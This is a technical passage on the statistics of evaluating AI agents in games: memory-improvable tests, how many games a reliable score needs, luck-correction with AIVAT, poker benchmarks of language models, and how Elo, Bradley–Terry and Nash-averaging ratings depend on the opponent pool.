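Tao and colleagues propose comparing agents that receive different amounts of information about the state. They call a test *memory-improvable* if agents with more information score higher when everything else is roughly equal. The difference in scores shows how much an agent could gain by remembering and inferring what it can't see.

They illustrate this with three versions of Battleship. In the hardest, the player learns only whether its last shot hit. In the second, it sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, which is everything a player with perfect memory would know. In the third, it also sees the ships. The score of an agent without memory on the hardest version is the floor. The second version sets a fair ceiling, because an agent with a good memory can reach it. The third usually sets a ceiling that no agent could reach without seeing the ships, so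 falling short of it is not a failure of memory.

The four-room illustration with the locked exit has the same structure. The floor is 63 per cent, perfect memory gives 81 and access to the full state gives 92. An agent that scores 81 per cent has gained all it can from memory, but it would appear 11 points short if an evaluator compared it only with the full-state score.

More information doesn't always lead to higher scores. Tao and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to learn to walk, and hid either the positions or the speeds of their joints. Contrary to their expectations, memoryless agents that saw the full state scored lower, more often than not, than agents with memory that saw only part of it. This happened, for example, with a four-legged robot and a two-legged one that could sense only positions.

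A learning agent can do worse with extra information, unlike a perfect reasoner, which can always ignore it. This is because the agent's score also depends on how well its network and training settings suit the task. The width of the network and the number of games the agent played in parallel both affected the results. A gain from adding memory in tests like these may have little to do with hidden information. Tao and colleagues therefore fix the general settings for each task and include only tasks where more information raises the score. In their final collection, all three memory-based methods scored above the floor and below the ceiling.

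### A check for designers

Before claiming that a game tests hidden information, a designer can run five checks, most of them inexpensive:

1. Record the commands from a winning game and replay them in new episodes with new seeds. If they keep winning, the hidden information makes no difference to an agent that knows the list.
2. Search for the best fixed list, or train an agent that receives only the turn number, and compare it with the best agent that can see. Random play is a useful minimum here. The ARC Prize Foundation ran random agents for up to a million steps and rejected levels that they solved more than once in 10,000 attempts.
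3. Run the same agent with and without its earlier observations, on the same seeds, and give both versions the turn number. With a language model, the harness can simply delete the earlier turns. A reliable difference shows that this agent benefits from memory, but no difference may mean only that it uses memory badly.
4. Give the agent an accurate record of everything it has seen, and then the full state. If its score falls, something other than missing information is holding it back, and the designer needs to find out what before interpreting the other comparisons.
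5. Keep the rival's goal the same in one set of episodes and redraw it in another. In each set, compare an agent that is told the goal with one that isn't, allowing both to practise first. If being told helps only when the goal changes, the agent has something to gain from working out what its rival wants.

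## How many games a reliable score needs

Most of these checks compare two scores, and a comparison based on too few games can mislead. If an agent wins 60 of 100 games with its memory and 55 of 100 without it, the gap may be due to luck. An evaluator can calculate how large a gap luck tends to produce, and use the same calculation to see how a better design could shrink it.

### The standard error of a win rate

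Let p be the agent's true chance of winning, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The variance of a result is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Squaring leaves 1 and 0 unchanged, so the variance of a single game is p − p², or p(1 − p). If the games are independent, their variances add up to np(1 − p) over n games. Dividing the number of wins by n to get the win rate divides this variance by n². The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one:

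SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For an agent that wins 60 per cent of its games, the variance of a single game is 0.24. Over 100 games, the standard error is √0.0024, or 4.9 percentage points. About 95 per cent of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so this agent's score could easily be between 51 and 69 per cent. Halving the error takes four times as many games. A margin of 5 points either way takes about 370 games, and a margin of 1 point takes about 9,200.

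In Clocktower Radio's ranking, Kimi K2.6 wins 74 per cent of its games on the evil side and MiMo-V2.5-Pro wins 58 per cent, a gap that luck could explain. If each match includes one game per side, these rates come from 34 and 26 games, and the formula gives standard errors of 7.5 and 9.7 points. The variances of two independent scores add, so the standard error of the 16-point gap is √(7.5² + 9.7²), or about 12 points. Two equally skilled models would differ by 16 points or more about one time in five.

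The standard error formula is unreliable for win rates near 0 or 100 per cent. An agent that wins all of its 20 games gets a standard error of zero, but an agent with a true win rate of 86 per cent would also win all 20 about one time in twenty.

### How much of the variation comes from the second character

In a harder version of the four-room illustration, the thief knows where the key is, heads straight for it and always takes it. Agent A plays well but not perfectly, winning 30 per cent of its games against the thief and 90 per cent against the wanderer, so it wins 60 per cent overall.

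The *law of total variance* divides the variance of 0.24 into two parts. If W is the result and θ the character's kind, then

Var(W) = E[Var(W | θ)] + Var(E[W | θ])

The first term is the average variance once we know the character. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 against the thief and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 against the wanderer, so the average is 0.15. The second term is the variance of the two win rates. They lie 0.3 below and 0.3 above the overall rate, so their variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The total is 0.24, and more than a third of it comes from the coin toss that picks the character, which the agent can't influence.

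An evaluator who controls the engine can remove this part of the variance by playing exactly 50 games against each character. The standard error over 100 games then falls from 4.9 to √(0.15 ÷ 100), or 3.9 points. If characters were drawn at random, the same precision would take 160 games.

A careless design can instead make this part larger. Suppose the evaluator draws a character ten times and plays ten games after each draw. That is still 100 games but only ten draws, so the variance of the score is 0.09 ÷ 10 + 0.15 ÷ 100 = 0.0105. The standard error is 10.2 points, about what 23 independent games would give. A test that plays a thousand games on only three maps has the same weakness.

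### The cost of comparing two agents

A comparison needs more games than a single score because both scores contain errors. Evaluators usually call a gap statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance only 5 per cent of the time if the agents were equally good. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real gap of a given size. For 80 per cent power, the true gap has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for the number of games that each agent must play gives

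n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

It takes about 1,500 games per agent to distinguish a 60 per cent win rate from a 65 per cent one. A 10-point gap, between 50 and 60 per cent, takes about 380 games per agent, and a 2-point gap, between 60 and 62 per cent, takes more than 9,000.

Some games are far too expensive to run 3,000 times. At the roughly $50 per game that Patel paid for Blood on the Clocktower, that would cost $150,000, compared with $450 at CrucibleBench's 15 cents per run. Fewer games are needed if each one gives a more detailed result than a win or a loss, which is partly why coding benchmarks with hundreds of problems need fewer complete runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 are enough to detect a 1-point improvement.

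### Winning every time

An average win rate doesn't show whether an agent will succeed every time. Evaluators measure this with *pass^k*, the probability that the agent succeeds on all of k attempts. Its value depends on what stays the same between attempts.

If the engine draws a new character for each game, agent A wins three in a row with probability 0.6³ = 0.22. If the same character stays for all three, the probability is

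½ × 0.3³ + ½ × 0.9³ = 0.38

The difference grows with k. Agent A has a 0.6 per cent chance of winning ten games in a row with new characters and a 17 per cent chance with the same one. It is more consistent in the second case only because it meets the wanderer half the time and nearly always beats it. An agent that wins 60 per cent of its games against each character has the same average as A, but its pass^3 is 0.22 in both cases. A higher pass^k can therefore hide a serious weakness against one kind of opponent.

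To estimate pass^k from m attempts at a task with c successes, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = (c choose k) ÷ (m choose k)

They then average this over the tasks. In the illustration, each character counts as a task. Suppose A plays ten games against each, winning three against the thief and nine against the wanderer. The estimates for k = 3 are 1/120 and 84/120, with an average of 0.35. Pooling the results as 12 wins in 20 games would give 0.19. Both calculations are correct, but only the first estimates how often A would beat the same character three times.

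### Two long poker matches

A reliable score in poker can take many hands. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards, share up to five public ones, and may bet all their chips at any time. The *big blind* is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand, and players measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. But a player can win or lose 100 or more big blinds in a single hand.

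In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand over a million hands between two programs. If Claudico's match varied as much, its standard error after 80,000 hands would be roughly 13 ÷ √80,000 = 0.046 big blinds per hand, or 4.6 per 100 hands. Claudico's loss of 9 big blinds per 100 hands would therefore be about two standard errors from zero. Detecting a professional's usual advantage of 5 big blinds per 100 hands with 80 per cent power would take about 530,000 hands.

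In January 2017, another program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four top professionals over 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports that the program won this time and that the result was statistically significant. Playing 50 per cent more hands reduces the standard error by only 18 per cent, so a larger margin of victory probably contributed more to the statistical significance than the extra hands did.

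### Shared seeds, swapped seats and duplicate deals

Evaluators can also get more information from each game. The simplest way to compare two agents is to let them play the same seeds. The variance of the difference between their results is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If both agents tend to win and lose on the same seeds, the covariance is positive, which reduces the variance of the difference. Suppose agent B beats the thief 40 per cent of the time and the wanderer 90 per cent, or 65 per cent overall. If the seed fixes only the character, the number of games needed to tell A from B falls from about 1,500 to 1,000 per agent. If the seed fixes everything, and B wins every game that A wins plus another 5 per cent of all games, 150 games are enough.

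The saving from shared seeds shrinks if the agents' games diverge early, as they often do when the engine draws from a single list of random numbers or the opponents are language models. Sharing seeds can even increase the error in the comparison if the same draw helps one agent and hurts the other. It also does little to make either agent's own score more precise, because an easy set of seeds raises both scores.

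Swapping seats removes the advantage of a particular position, such as moving first in chess. Each pair of agents plays twice, once in each position. This takes few extra games and is usually worth doing in two-player games. With six players there are 720 possible seatings, so the evaluator can usually play only a sample of them.

*Duplicate deals* combine the two methods. The players play a hand, then swap seats and play it again with the same cards, so each gets the other's good and bad luck. If σ² is the variance of one hand and ρ the correlation between an agent's two results, the average of the pair has variance

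σ²(1 + ρ) ÷ 2

The correlation ρ is zero for two unrelated hands. If the cards decided everything, ρ would be −1 and the luck would cancel out. But the players make different decisions with the same cards, which adds more luck. A correlation of −0.2 would reduce the number of hands needed by only a fifth. Schmid describes the improvement in poker as modest.

Players who replay a deal with the cards swapped may remember the cards from the first hand. The organisers of the Claudico and Libratus matches therefore paired the professionals and put them in separate rooms. One member of each pair played the original deal against the program, and the other played it with the cards swapped. With a language model, the harness can instead start each hand with an empty memory, but this can't test whether the agent learns about its opponent over many hands.

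### How AIVAT corrects for luck

AIVAT, the *action-informed value assessment tool*, corrects the result of each game for luck. It uses a *value estimate*, u, of the score the agent can expect from each point in the game. Whenever chance decides something, the evaluator averages u over every possible outcome, weighted by probability, and subtracts u for the actual outcome. The difference is positive if the agent was unlucky and negative if it was lucky, and the evaluator adds it to the final score.

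In the four-room illustration, suppose u is 0.3 when the character is a thief and 0.9 when it is a wanderer. The average is 0.6, so the correction is +0.3 for a thief and −0.3 for a wanderer:

| Character | Score for a win | Score for a loss | Agent A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Wanderer | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

Agent A now has the same average score against both characters, and the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.15. This is as good as playing exactly 50 games against each character, but the evaluator doesn't have to control the draws.

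AIVAT extends this method to players' decisions. If the evaluator knows how often a player would choose each action, it can treat that player's choice as a chance event with known odds. AIVAT also averages over all the private cards that a player with a known strategy might have held. It can do this because opponents can't see those cards, so they would have acted the same way if the player had made the same bets with different cards.

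Let H be a set of states that differ only in the private information of the players whose strategies are known. Let π(h) be the part of the probability of reaching state h that comes from chance and from those players. If o is the choice that occurred and h·a is the state after choice a in state h, the correction for that choice is

k_H = [Σₐ Σₕ π(h·a) uₕ(a)] ÷ [Σₕ π(h)] − [Σₕ π(h·o) uₕ(o)] ÷ [Σₕ π(h·o)]

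The first fraction is the expected value before the choice, and the second is the expected value after it. AIVAT adds up these corrections for all the choices in the game and adds the total to a base score, which is the final result averaged over the private cards that the known players might have held.

The corrections don't favour either player, because each has an average of zero. The opponent contributes the same factor, c, to the probability of every state in H. The game reaches H with probability c × Σₕ π(h), and multiplying this by the first fraction gives c × Σₐ Σₕ π(h·a) uₕ(a). The game reaches H and continues with choice a with probability c × Σₕ π(h·a). Multiplying this by the second fraction, with a in place of o, and summing over all choices gives the same expression, so the two parts of the correction cancel on average. Burch and colleagues prove that the average is zero for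 any fixed value estimate, however poor, so an agent can't raise its expected score by playing to exploit the correction.

A good estimate does matter for precision, though. Burch and colleagues tested several methods on a million hands between two copies of the same poker program:

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in big blinds | Hands needed, compared with counting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 | 100% |
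| Correcting for the cards only | 10.6 | 67% |
| Also averaging over one player's private cards | 8.0 | 38% |
| AIVAT, with one known strategy | 4.0 | 10% |

In a much smaller game, Leduc hold'em, the value estimates were almost perfect and AIVAT removed more than 99 per cent of the standard deviation. When one player called or raised at random, the estimates fitted the game less well and the reduction was between 48 and 75 per cent.

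AIVAT soon proved useful in matches with people. The program DeepStack played professionals, 11 of whom completed 3,000 hands each. Schmid reports that it was ahead of all 11, and that its lead was statistically significant against ten. Against the player who did best, it won 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12. Counting chips would have given a margin of about 47, based on a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand.

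### Language models as opponents

AIVAT requires the odds of every chance event, a complete record of the game including the hidden cards, and a value estimate. The evaluator must also know at least one player's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each set of private cards that player might have held. The agent being tested can remain a black box if the evaluator knows its opponent's strategy.

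A language model rarely meets this last requirement. If it answers without reasoning first and the provider reveals its token probabilities, an evaluator can work out how likely each action was. But a model that reasons first can reach the same action through too many different texts for anyone to add up their probabilities. The evaluator could instead ask the model many times and count its answers. In poker, if the opponent's two cards are known, a player could hold any of 1,225 pairs before any public cards appear. Collecting a hundred answers for each pair would take 122,500 calls to the model for one decision, and errors in the counts would remove the guarantee that the corrections average zero.

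Conversation makes this even harder, because a player in Werewolf can say almost anything and there is no short list of alternative actions to average over. The evaluator can still correct for how the roles were dealt, because the odds of each deal are known.

Poker tests between language models can correct for the luck of the cards without knowing any player's strategy, so *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) is too pessimistic in arguing that they would have to rely on uncorrected results. In Burch and colleagues' test, that correction alone reduced the number of hands needed by a third. AIVAT, which also uses a player's known strategy, reduced it by 90 per cent. This is a strong practical reason to test language models against a conventional program, which can supply that strategy.

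### Poker tests of language models in 2026

Provost and colleagues offer such an opponent, GTO Wizard AI. It plays close to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average in a two-player game like this, and the benchmark applies AIVAT to every hand. In March 2026, they published results for language models that had each played 5,000 hands. The table shows big blinds won per 100 hands:

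| Model | Chips won | AIVAT score | Standard error of AIVAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |

Two of the models won chips from an opponent that plays far better than they do. GPT-5.4 is 55 big blinds ahead of GPT-5.3 by chips alone, but 1.8 behind after the correction. The standard error is 4.8, so the results don't show which model is better. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours, which makes a much longer match unattractive.

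The number of hands needed for a given precision depends on the agent. GPT-5.4 Nano had a standard error of 15.3, five times that of GPT-5.3, so it would need about 25 times as many hands for an equally precise score. One likely reason is that weak players reach unusual situations with large pots, where value estimates based on good play are less accurate.

PokerSkill uses the same opponent to test a harness. A program classifies the cards and the betting so far, retrieves advice written by expert players, and narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions. The language model then picks one. Each model played at least 5,000 hands, in April and May 2026:

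| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| The rules alone, with no language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

Li and colleagues describe the margins of error for PokerSkill as one standard error in one place and as 95 per cent intervals in another. If they are standard errors, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are each about 2.3 standard errors, which is statistically significant, but the improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 is only 1.2, which could easily be luck. If they are 95 per cent intervals, all three improvements are significant.

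GPT-5.5 also did better than Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill, by 2.3 big blinds. Li and colleagues correctly note that this gap isn't significant. If the margins are standard errors, detecting a gap of that size with 80 per cent power would take about 95,000 hands per model. At the reported prices of 30 cents a hand for GPT-5.5 and 7 cents for Claude, this would cost about $35,000.

Li and colleagues say that AIVAT reduces the variance about thirtyfold, so that 5,000 hands are as informative as 150,000 without it. Provost and colleagues, who run the opponent and supply the AIVAT scores, claim that it reduces the number of hands needed tenfold, as it did in Burch and colleagues' tests, which would make 5,000 hands worth about 50,000. The choice of figure affects estimates of how many hands a test without AIVAT would need, but not the margins in the table, which come from the corrected results.

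### When the value estimate is bad

A poor value estimate leaves the average correct but can make the score less precise than no correction. Suppose the evaluator of the four-room game swaps the two characters' values, with u = 0.9 for the thief and 0.3 for the wanderer. Agent A's average corrected score is then 0 against the thief and 1.2 against the wanderer. The overall average is still 0.6, but the variance rises from 0.24 without correction to 0.51, and the standard error over 100 games rises from 4.9 to 7.1 points.

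A correction for luck can also increase the standard error with real data. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, examined 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus played against five professionals at a time. Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. Its developers had used AIVAT with the program's own strategy and found that it was winning by 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. Kim and Sandholm didn't have that strategy, so they could correct only for the cards. They trained a value estimate on a small sample of the hands, and the standard error rose from 8.8 to 9.9.

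Kim and Sandholm then gave less weight to hands where the value estimate was uncertain, which reduced the standard error to 7.5. Reaching the same standard error takes 43 per cent fewer hands than with equal weights. But the weighting biases the score if the agent tends to do better or worse in the uncertain hands than in the others. They estimated this bias at 0.3 big blinds, much smaller than the reduction in the standard error.

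An evaluator who chooses the value estimate after seeing the results can do much more damage. Suppose the agent happened to meet the thief in six of ten games and the wanderer in four. If u is 5 points higher for the wanderer than for the thief, each game against the thief gets a correction of +2.5 and each game against the wanderer gets −2.5. The average correction is +0.5, which raises a win rate of 40 per cent to 90 per cent. Reversing the estimate would make the average correction −0.5. The proof that corrections average zero doesn't apply, because the evaluator chose u knowing which character had appeared more often.

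Kim and Sandholm did this deliberately with the Pluribus data. When they fitted the value estimate to make the scores vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win about 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They then fitted other estimates to "prove" that every player was both a winner and a loser, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰.

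They stress that the original Pluribus result was sound and that they know of no published study that made this mistake. They advise finalizing the value estimate before collecting the results. Publishing the estimate in advance would let other researchers check that it hadn't changed, but GTO Wizard AI is proprietary, so users of its benchmark have to trust the company.

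## How the choice of opponents changes a score

Correcting for luck makes a score more precise, but the score still describes play against particular opponents. In the harder version of the four-room illustration, where the thief heads straight for the key, agent A wins 30 per cent of its games against the thief and 90 per cent against the wanderer. Suppose its competitor is now a different agent B, which wins 70 per cent against the thief and 50 per cent against the wanderer. Which agent is ahead depends on the *opponent pool*, the set of players that an agent meets in the test and how often each appears:

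| Share of thieves | Agent A wins | Agent B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 54% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 42% | 66% |

If t is the share of thieves, A wins 0.9 − 0.6t of its games and B wins 0.5 + 0.2t. They are level at t = 0.5, and each further increase of 10 percentage points in the share of thieves adds 8 percentage points to B's lead. A million games would measure each win rate almost exactly but would not show which agent is better, because that depends on the share of thieves. An evaluator needs a reason to prefer one mix, such as knowing how often the agent will meet thieves in real use. Otherwise, it is better to publish the win rates against each character so that readers can work out the score for any mix.

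The mix can also change by accident. Suppose the designer adds three new thieves for variety, but they behave exactly like the first. If the engine picks one of the five characters at random, 80 per cent of games now have a thief, and B leads by 24 points.

### Ratings from matches

When agents play against each other, the pool consists of the other entrants, and a raw win rate depends on how strong they were. Rating systems try to correct for this. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each agent i a positive strength γᵢ and predicts that

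P(i beats j) = γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Setting R = 400 log₁₀ γ gives the Elo formula used for the Clocktower ranking, in which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The odds depend only on the gap between ratings, so the publisher can put zero anywhere.

The two names usually stand for different ways of finding the numbers. A classic Elo system updates both players' ratings after each game:

new R = old R + K × (result − expected result)

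Here K is a constant that sets the size of the step. Recent games count most, which suits people, who improve or get out of practice. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the games at once, so their order makes no difference, which suits a language model whose weights stay fixed. If Wᵢ is the number of games that agent i won, counting a draw as half a win, and Nᵢⱼ is the number it played against j, the best-fitting strengths satisfy

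Wᵢ = Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ)

The right-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts. An agent that wins half its games against strong opponents therefore gets a higher rating than one that wins half against weak ones. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind a large public leaderboard of chatbots, uses the same model.

The model can also compare agents that have never played each other, because it multiplies odds. If X beats Y 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If Y beats Z just as often, the model gives X odds of 2.25 to 1 against Z, or a 69 per cent chance of winning. This saves many games. Foaster had every pair of its seven models play ten matches, for a total of 210, but doing the same with 39 models would take 7,410. The saving depends on assuming that a single number describes an agent's strength against every opponent.

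### A cycle of three strategies

That assumption fails when strategies beat each other in a circle. In an invented example, three programs play a game like StarCraft. One attacks early, one spends everything on its economy, and one builds defences first. The attacker usually beats the economy builder, which has few soldiers. The economy builder usually beats the defender, which has spent its money on walls, and the defender usually beats the attacker. The favourite in each pairing wins 80 per cent of the time.

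Each program wins half its games overall, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest in every pairing, although none of the pairings is even.

Suppose somebody now enters a second copy of the economy program, and every pair again plays equally often. The attacker's average rises to 60 per cent, because it has two easy opponents instead of one, and the defender's falls to 40 per cent. The fit puts the attacker 53 points above the economy programs and the defender 53 points below them. It therefore predicts that the attacker will beat the defender 65 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent, and playing more games would make this prediction more precise without correcting it.

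Some methods give each agent more than one number. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a multidimensional Elo rating that can represent cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that people can still manipulate this rating by adding copies of an agent. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* uses about 38,000 matches in 30 games to place models and games in a shared space of a few skills. It also separates matches that ended early, through timeouts or repeated invalid moves, from those that ended in a proper win, loss or draw. Under a single rating, an agent that often breaks the rules can look the same as one that is often outplayed.

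### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a way to calculate the mix of opponents. In *Nash averaging*, two imaginary players play a game whose payoffs come from the results table. When the table compares agents with tasks, one player picks an agent and wants a high score, and the other picks a task and wants a low one. Each may choose at random, with any probabilities. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own probabilities. An agent's rating is its average score across the tasks, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities.

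In the four-room illustration, one player chooses between agents A and B, and the other chooses between two opponents, the thief and the wanderer. If the second player chose the thief more than half the time, the first would send B and win more than 60 per cent of games. If it chose the wanderer more than half the time, the first would send A and do the same. In equilibrium, the second player therefore chooses each opponent half the time, and A and B each win 60 per cent.

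The three redundant thieves no longer matter, because the second player still picks a thief half the time and divides that half among the four versions. When several mixes work equally well, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with *maximum entropy*, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible. The same method handles the extra economy program, with both imaginary players now picking programs. The equilibrium gives one third each to attack, economy and defence, splits economy's third between its two copies, and rates every program at 50 per cent. These equal ratings summarise a cycle fairly, but they no longer show which program beats which.

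*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes it as an advantage that game-theoretic ratings are unaffected by copies, or *clones*. This property can change conclusions about real agents. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to Atari results, human players tied with the best programs of the time, which suggested that the programs had not surpassed people.

But an agent that is not a copy can change the ratings a lot. Suppose agent C joins, winning 65 per cent against the thief and 95 per cent against the wanderer. The second player now picks the thief 90 per cent of the time. B and C both score 68 per cent against this mix, while A drops from 60 to 36 per cent even though its play has not changed.

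*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* raises two related objections. Scores based on the equilibrium may depend on only a few tasks and leave out the rest of the data, just as the wanderer barely counts here. The method also has no way to give more weight to tasks that matter more. If an agent will mostly meet wanderers in real use, its score against 90 per cent thieves is the wrong guide, even though an objective procedure chose that mix.

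### The Werewolf leaderboard

Google runs Game Arena with Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) presents Werewolf as the arena's first team game with several agents. Models play both sides. The leaderboard Google published in February 2026 ranked models by an "Equilibrium Rating" and listed the average cost of a game. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places.

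An equilibrium rating, such as Nash averaging, generally measures a model against a mix of opponents, tasks or roles that the calculation selects. *polarix*, a software library for such ratings, describes the equilibrium as adapting continually to the strongest players, under an objective the evaluator defines. A model's rating therefore depends on the other players, and the gap between two models' ratings can't be converted into a win rate, as an Elo gap can.

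Werewolf is harder to rate than a two-player contest because a game with more than two players can have several equilibria that lead to different ratings. The evaluator then also needs a rule for choosing an equilibrium. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* develops equilibrium ratings for such games.

Roles raise the same problem as the mix of thieves and wanderers. In *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an earlier test with eight players, two werewolves play against a seer, a doctor and four villagers. Suppose model X wins 60 per cent of its games on the village side and 40 per cent as a werewolf, while model Y wins 50 and 70 per cent. If the engine assigns seats at random, each model is a werewolf a quarter of the time, and both win 55 per cent overall. If the evaluator weights the two sides equally, Y leads by 60 to 50. A single score per model, like those on the leaderboard,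 can't show which is the better liar. Foaster and Clocktower Radio avoid this problem by reporting the two sides separately.

In team games, it is harder to tell how much each model contributed to the result. When six different models win together as the village, the win is evidence about all six, but one good player may have been mostly responsible. The evaluator can vary the line-ups over many games to estimate each model's contribution, or fill all of a team's seats with copies of one model. Using copies makes it clear which model earned the result, but it also rewards models that cooperate well with copies of themselves.

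### Ten games on one scale

Game Arena has since expanded beyond Werewolf. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a combined leaderboard for 39 models in ten other games. In five of them, including chess and checkers, both players see everything. Poker, bargaining and Dark Hex hide some information. In Dark Hex, a player discovers an opponent's stone only by trying to place one on the same cell. The last two games are played between teams of two, and each team is two copies of one model.

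To combine the games, they reduce each episode to a win, a draw or a loss and fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the results. They weight each episode by 1/N, where N is the number of episodes for its game, so each game counts equally. Without this weighting, poker, with almost 30,000 episodes, would count more than three times as much as chess, with fewer than 9,000.

Playing every pair equally often would have taken 384,200 episodes. A scheduler reduced this to 147,015, a saving of 61.7 per cent, and cut the cost of running the models from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Within each game, it fits the ratings every few minutes. If d is the fitted gap between two models and V the estimated variance of that gap, its confidence that it has them in the right order is

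q = Φ(|d| ÷ √V)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Until q passes 0.95, the pair keeps its full quota of games. Above that, the share of the quota that remains is 1 − [(q − 0.95) ÷ 0.05]³. With a quota of 100, the scheduler asks for 78 games at q = 0.98 and 48 at q = 0.99. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 96 per cent of their quota, and pairs at least 500 points apart used about 16 per cent.

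The scheduler overcounted results in the two team games. It compared each player on one team with each player on the other, so a single episode produced four identical records. The formula treats these copies as independent games, which halves the standard error without adding any information. If two models are one standard error apart when each episode is counted once, q should be 0.84 and the pair should keep its full quota. With four copies, the gap looks like two standard errors, q rises to 0.98, and the scheduler starts to cut games from a comparison that is still undecided.

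Plomecka and colleagues disclose the error and estimate its effect. In simulations, the four copies raised the share of supposedly settled pairs that were in the wrong order from 0.26 to 1.68 per cent in Word Association, and from 0.03 to 0.43 per cent in the Coin Game. In the other eight games, which the error didn't affect, the saving was 61.9 per cent of episodes. With correct counting, the saving over all ten would be about 59 per cent. The final ratings use one record per episode, so the copies affected them only by ending some comparisons early.

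Only chess had a complete set of real games to check the scheduler against, from an earlier tournament in which 18 models played 6,120 games. When those records were replayed in 200 random orders, the scheduler found the full tournament's top five every time, using 24 per cent of the games. Spreading the same number of games evenly found them in 55 per cent of the orders. The scheduler was less successful at identifying the winner, and put the runner-up first 78 per cent of the time. Only 7 points separated those two models in the full tournament. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* proposes another rule for choosing which models to compare next.

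The combined rating also hides large differences between games. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 356, which implies that Gemini would win about 60 per cent of matches between them. But in Dots and Boxes, Gemini ranks last of the 39 models and Claude ranks first. The ratings for that game alone give Gemini less than a 1 per cent chance of beating Claude.

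Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resemble agents A and B. In the arena's first release, they were rated 247 and 243. In their direct matches at four of the board games, Claude won 54, drew 1 and lost 13. But GPT-5.6 Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker matches. A suite with more card games and fewer board games would have put GPT-5.6 Sol clearly ahead. Plomecka and colleagues therefore publish separate ratings for each game, and they tried six other ways of combining the results. Each method kept at least four of the top five models in the top five and changed the order of between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models.

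### Why a rating can fall while the agent stays the same

GPT-5.5 led the arena with a rating of 310.6 when the pool had 23 models. After the pool grew to 39, the same model in the same harness ranked fifth, with 283.6. It fell four places because better models arrived, which is what a ranking should show. The 27-point drop in its rating needs another explanation, because a Bradley–Terry rating is supposed to account for the strength of opponents.

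Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in GPT-5.5's rating, because the two 95 per cent intervals, 302 to 319 and 277 to 290, don't overlap. A simple shift in the scale's zero point doesn't explain it either, because Plomecka and colleagues set the average rating of the 15 unchanged models to the same value in both releases. GPT-5.5, which was also unchanged, fell relative to that average, and its predicted win rate against an opponent with that rating dropped from 70 to 66 per cent.

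The set of matches changed because sixteen models joined and eight old ones returned in an updated harness, which raised those eight models' ratings by 21 to 101 points. If the new models are unusually good at the games GPT-5.5 used to win easily, its single rating has to fall to fit the new results. GPT-5.4 mini, also unchanged, rose by 19 points over the same period. Only 2 of the 105 pairs among the 15 unchanged models switched order.

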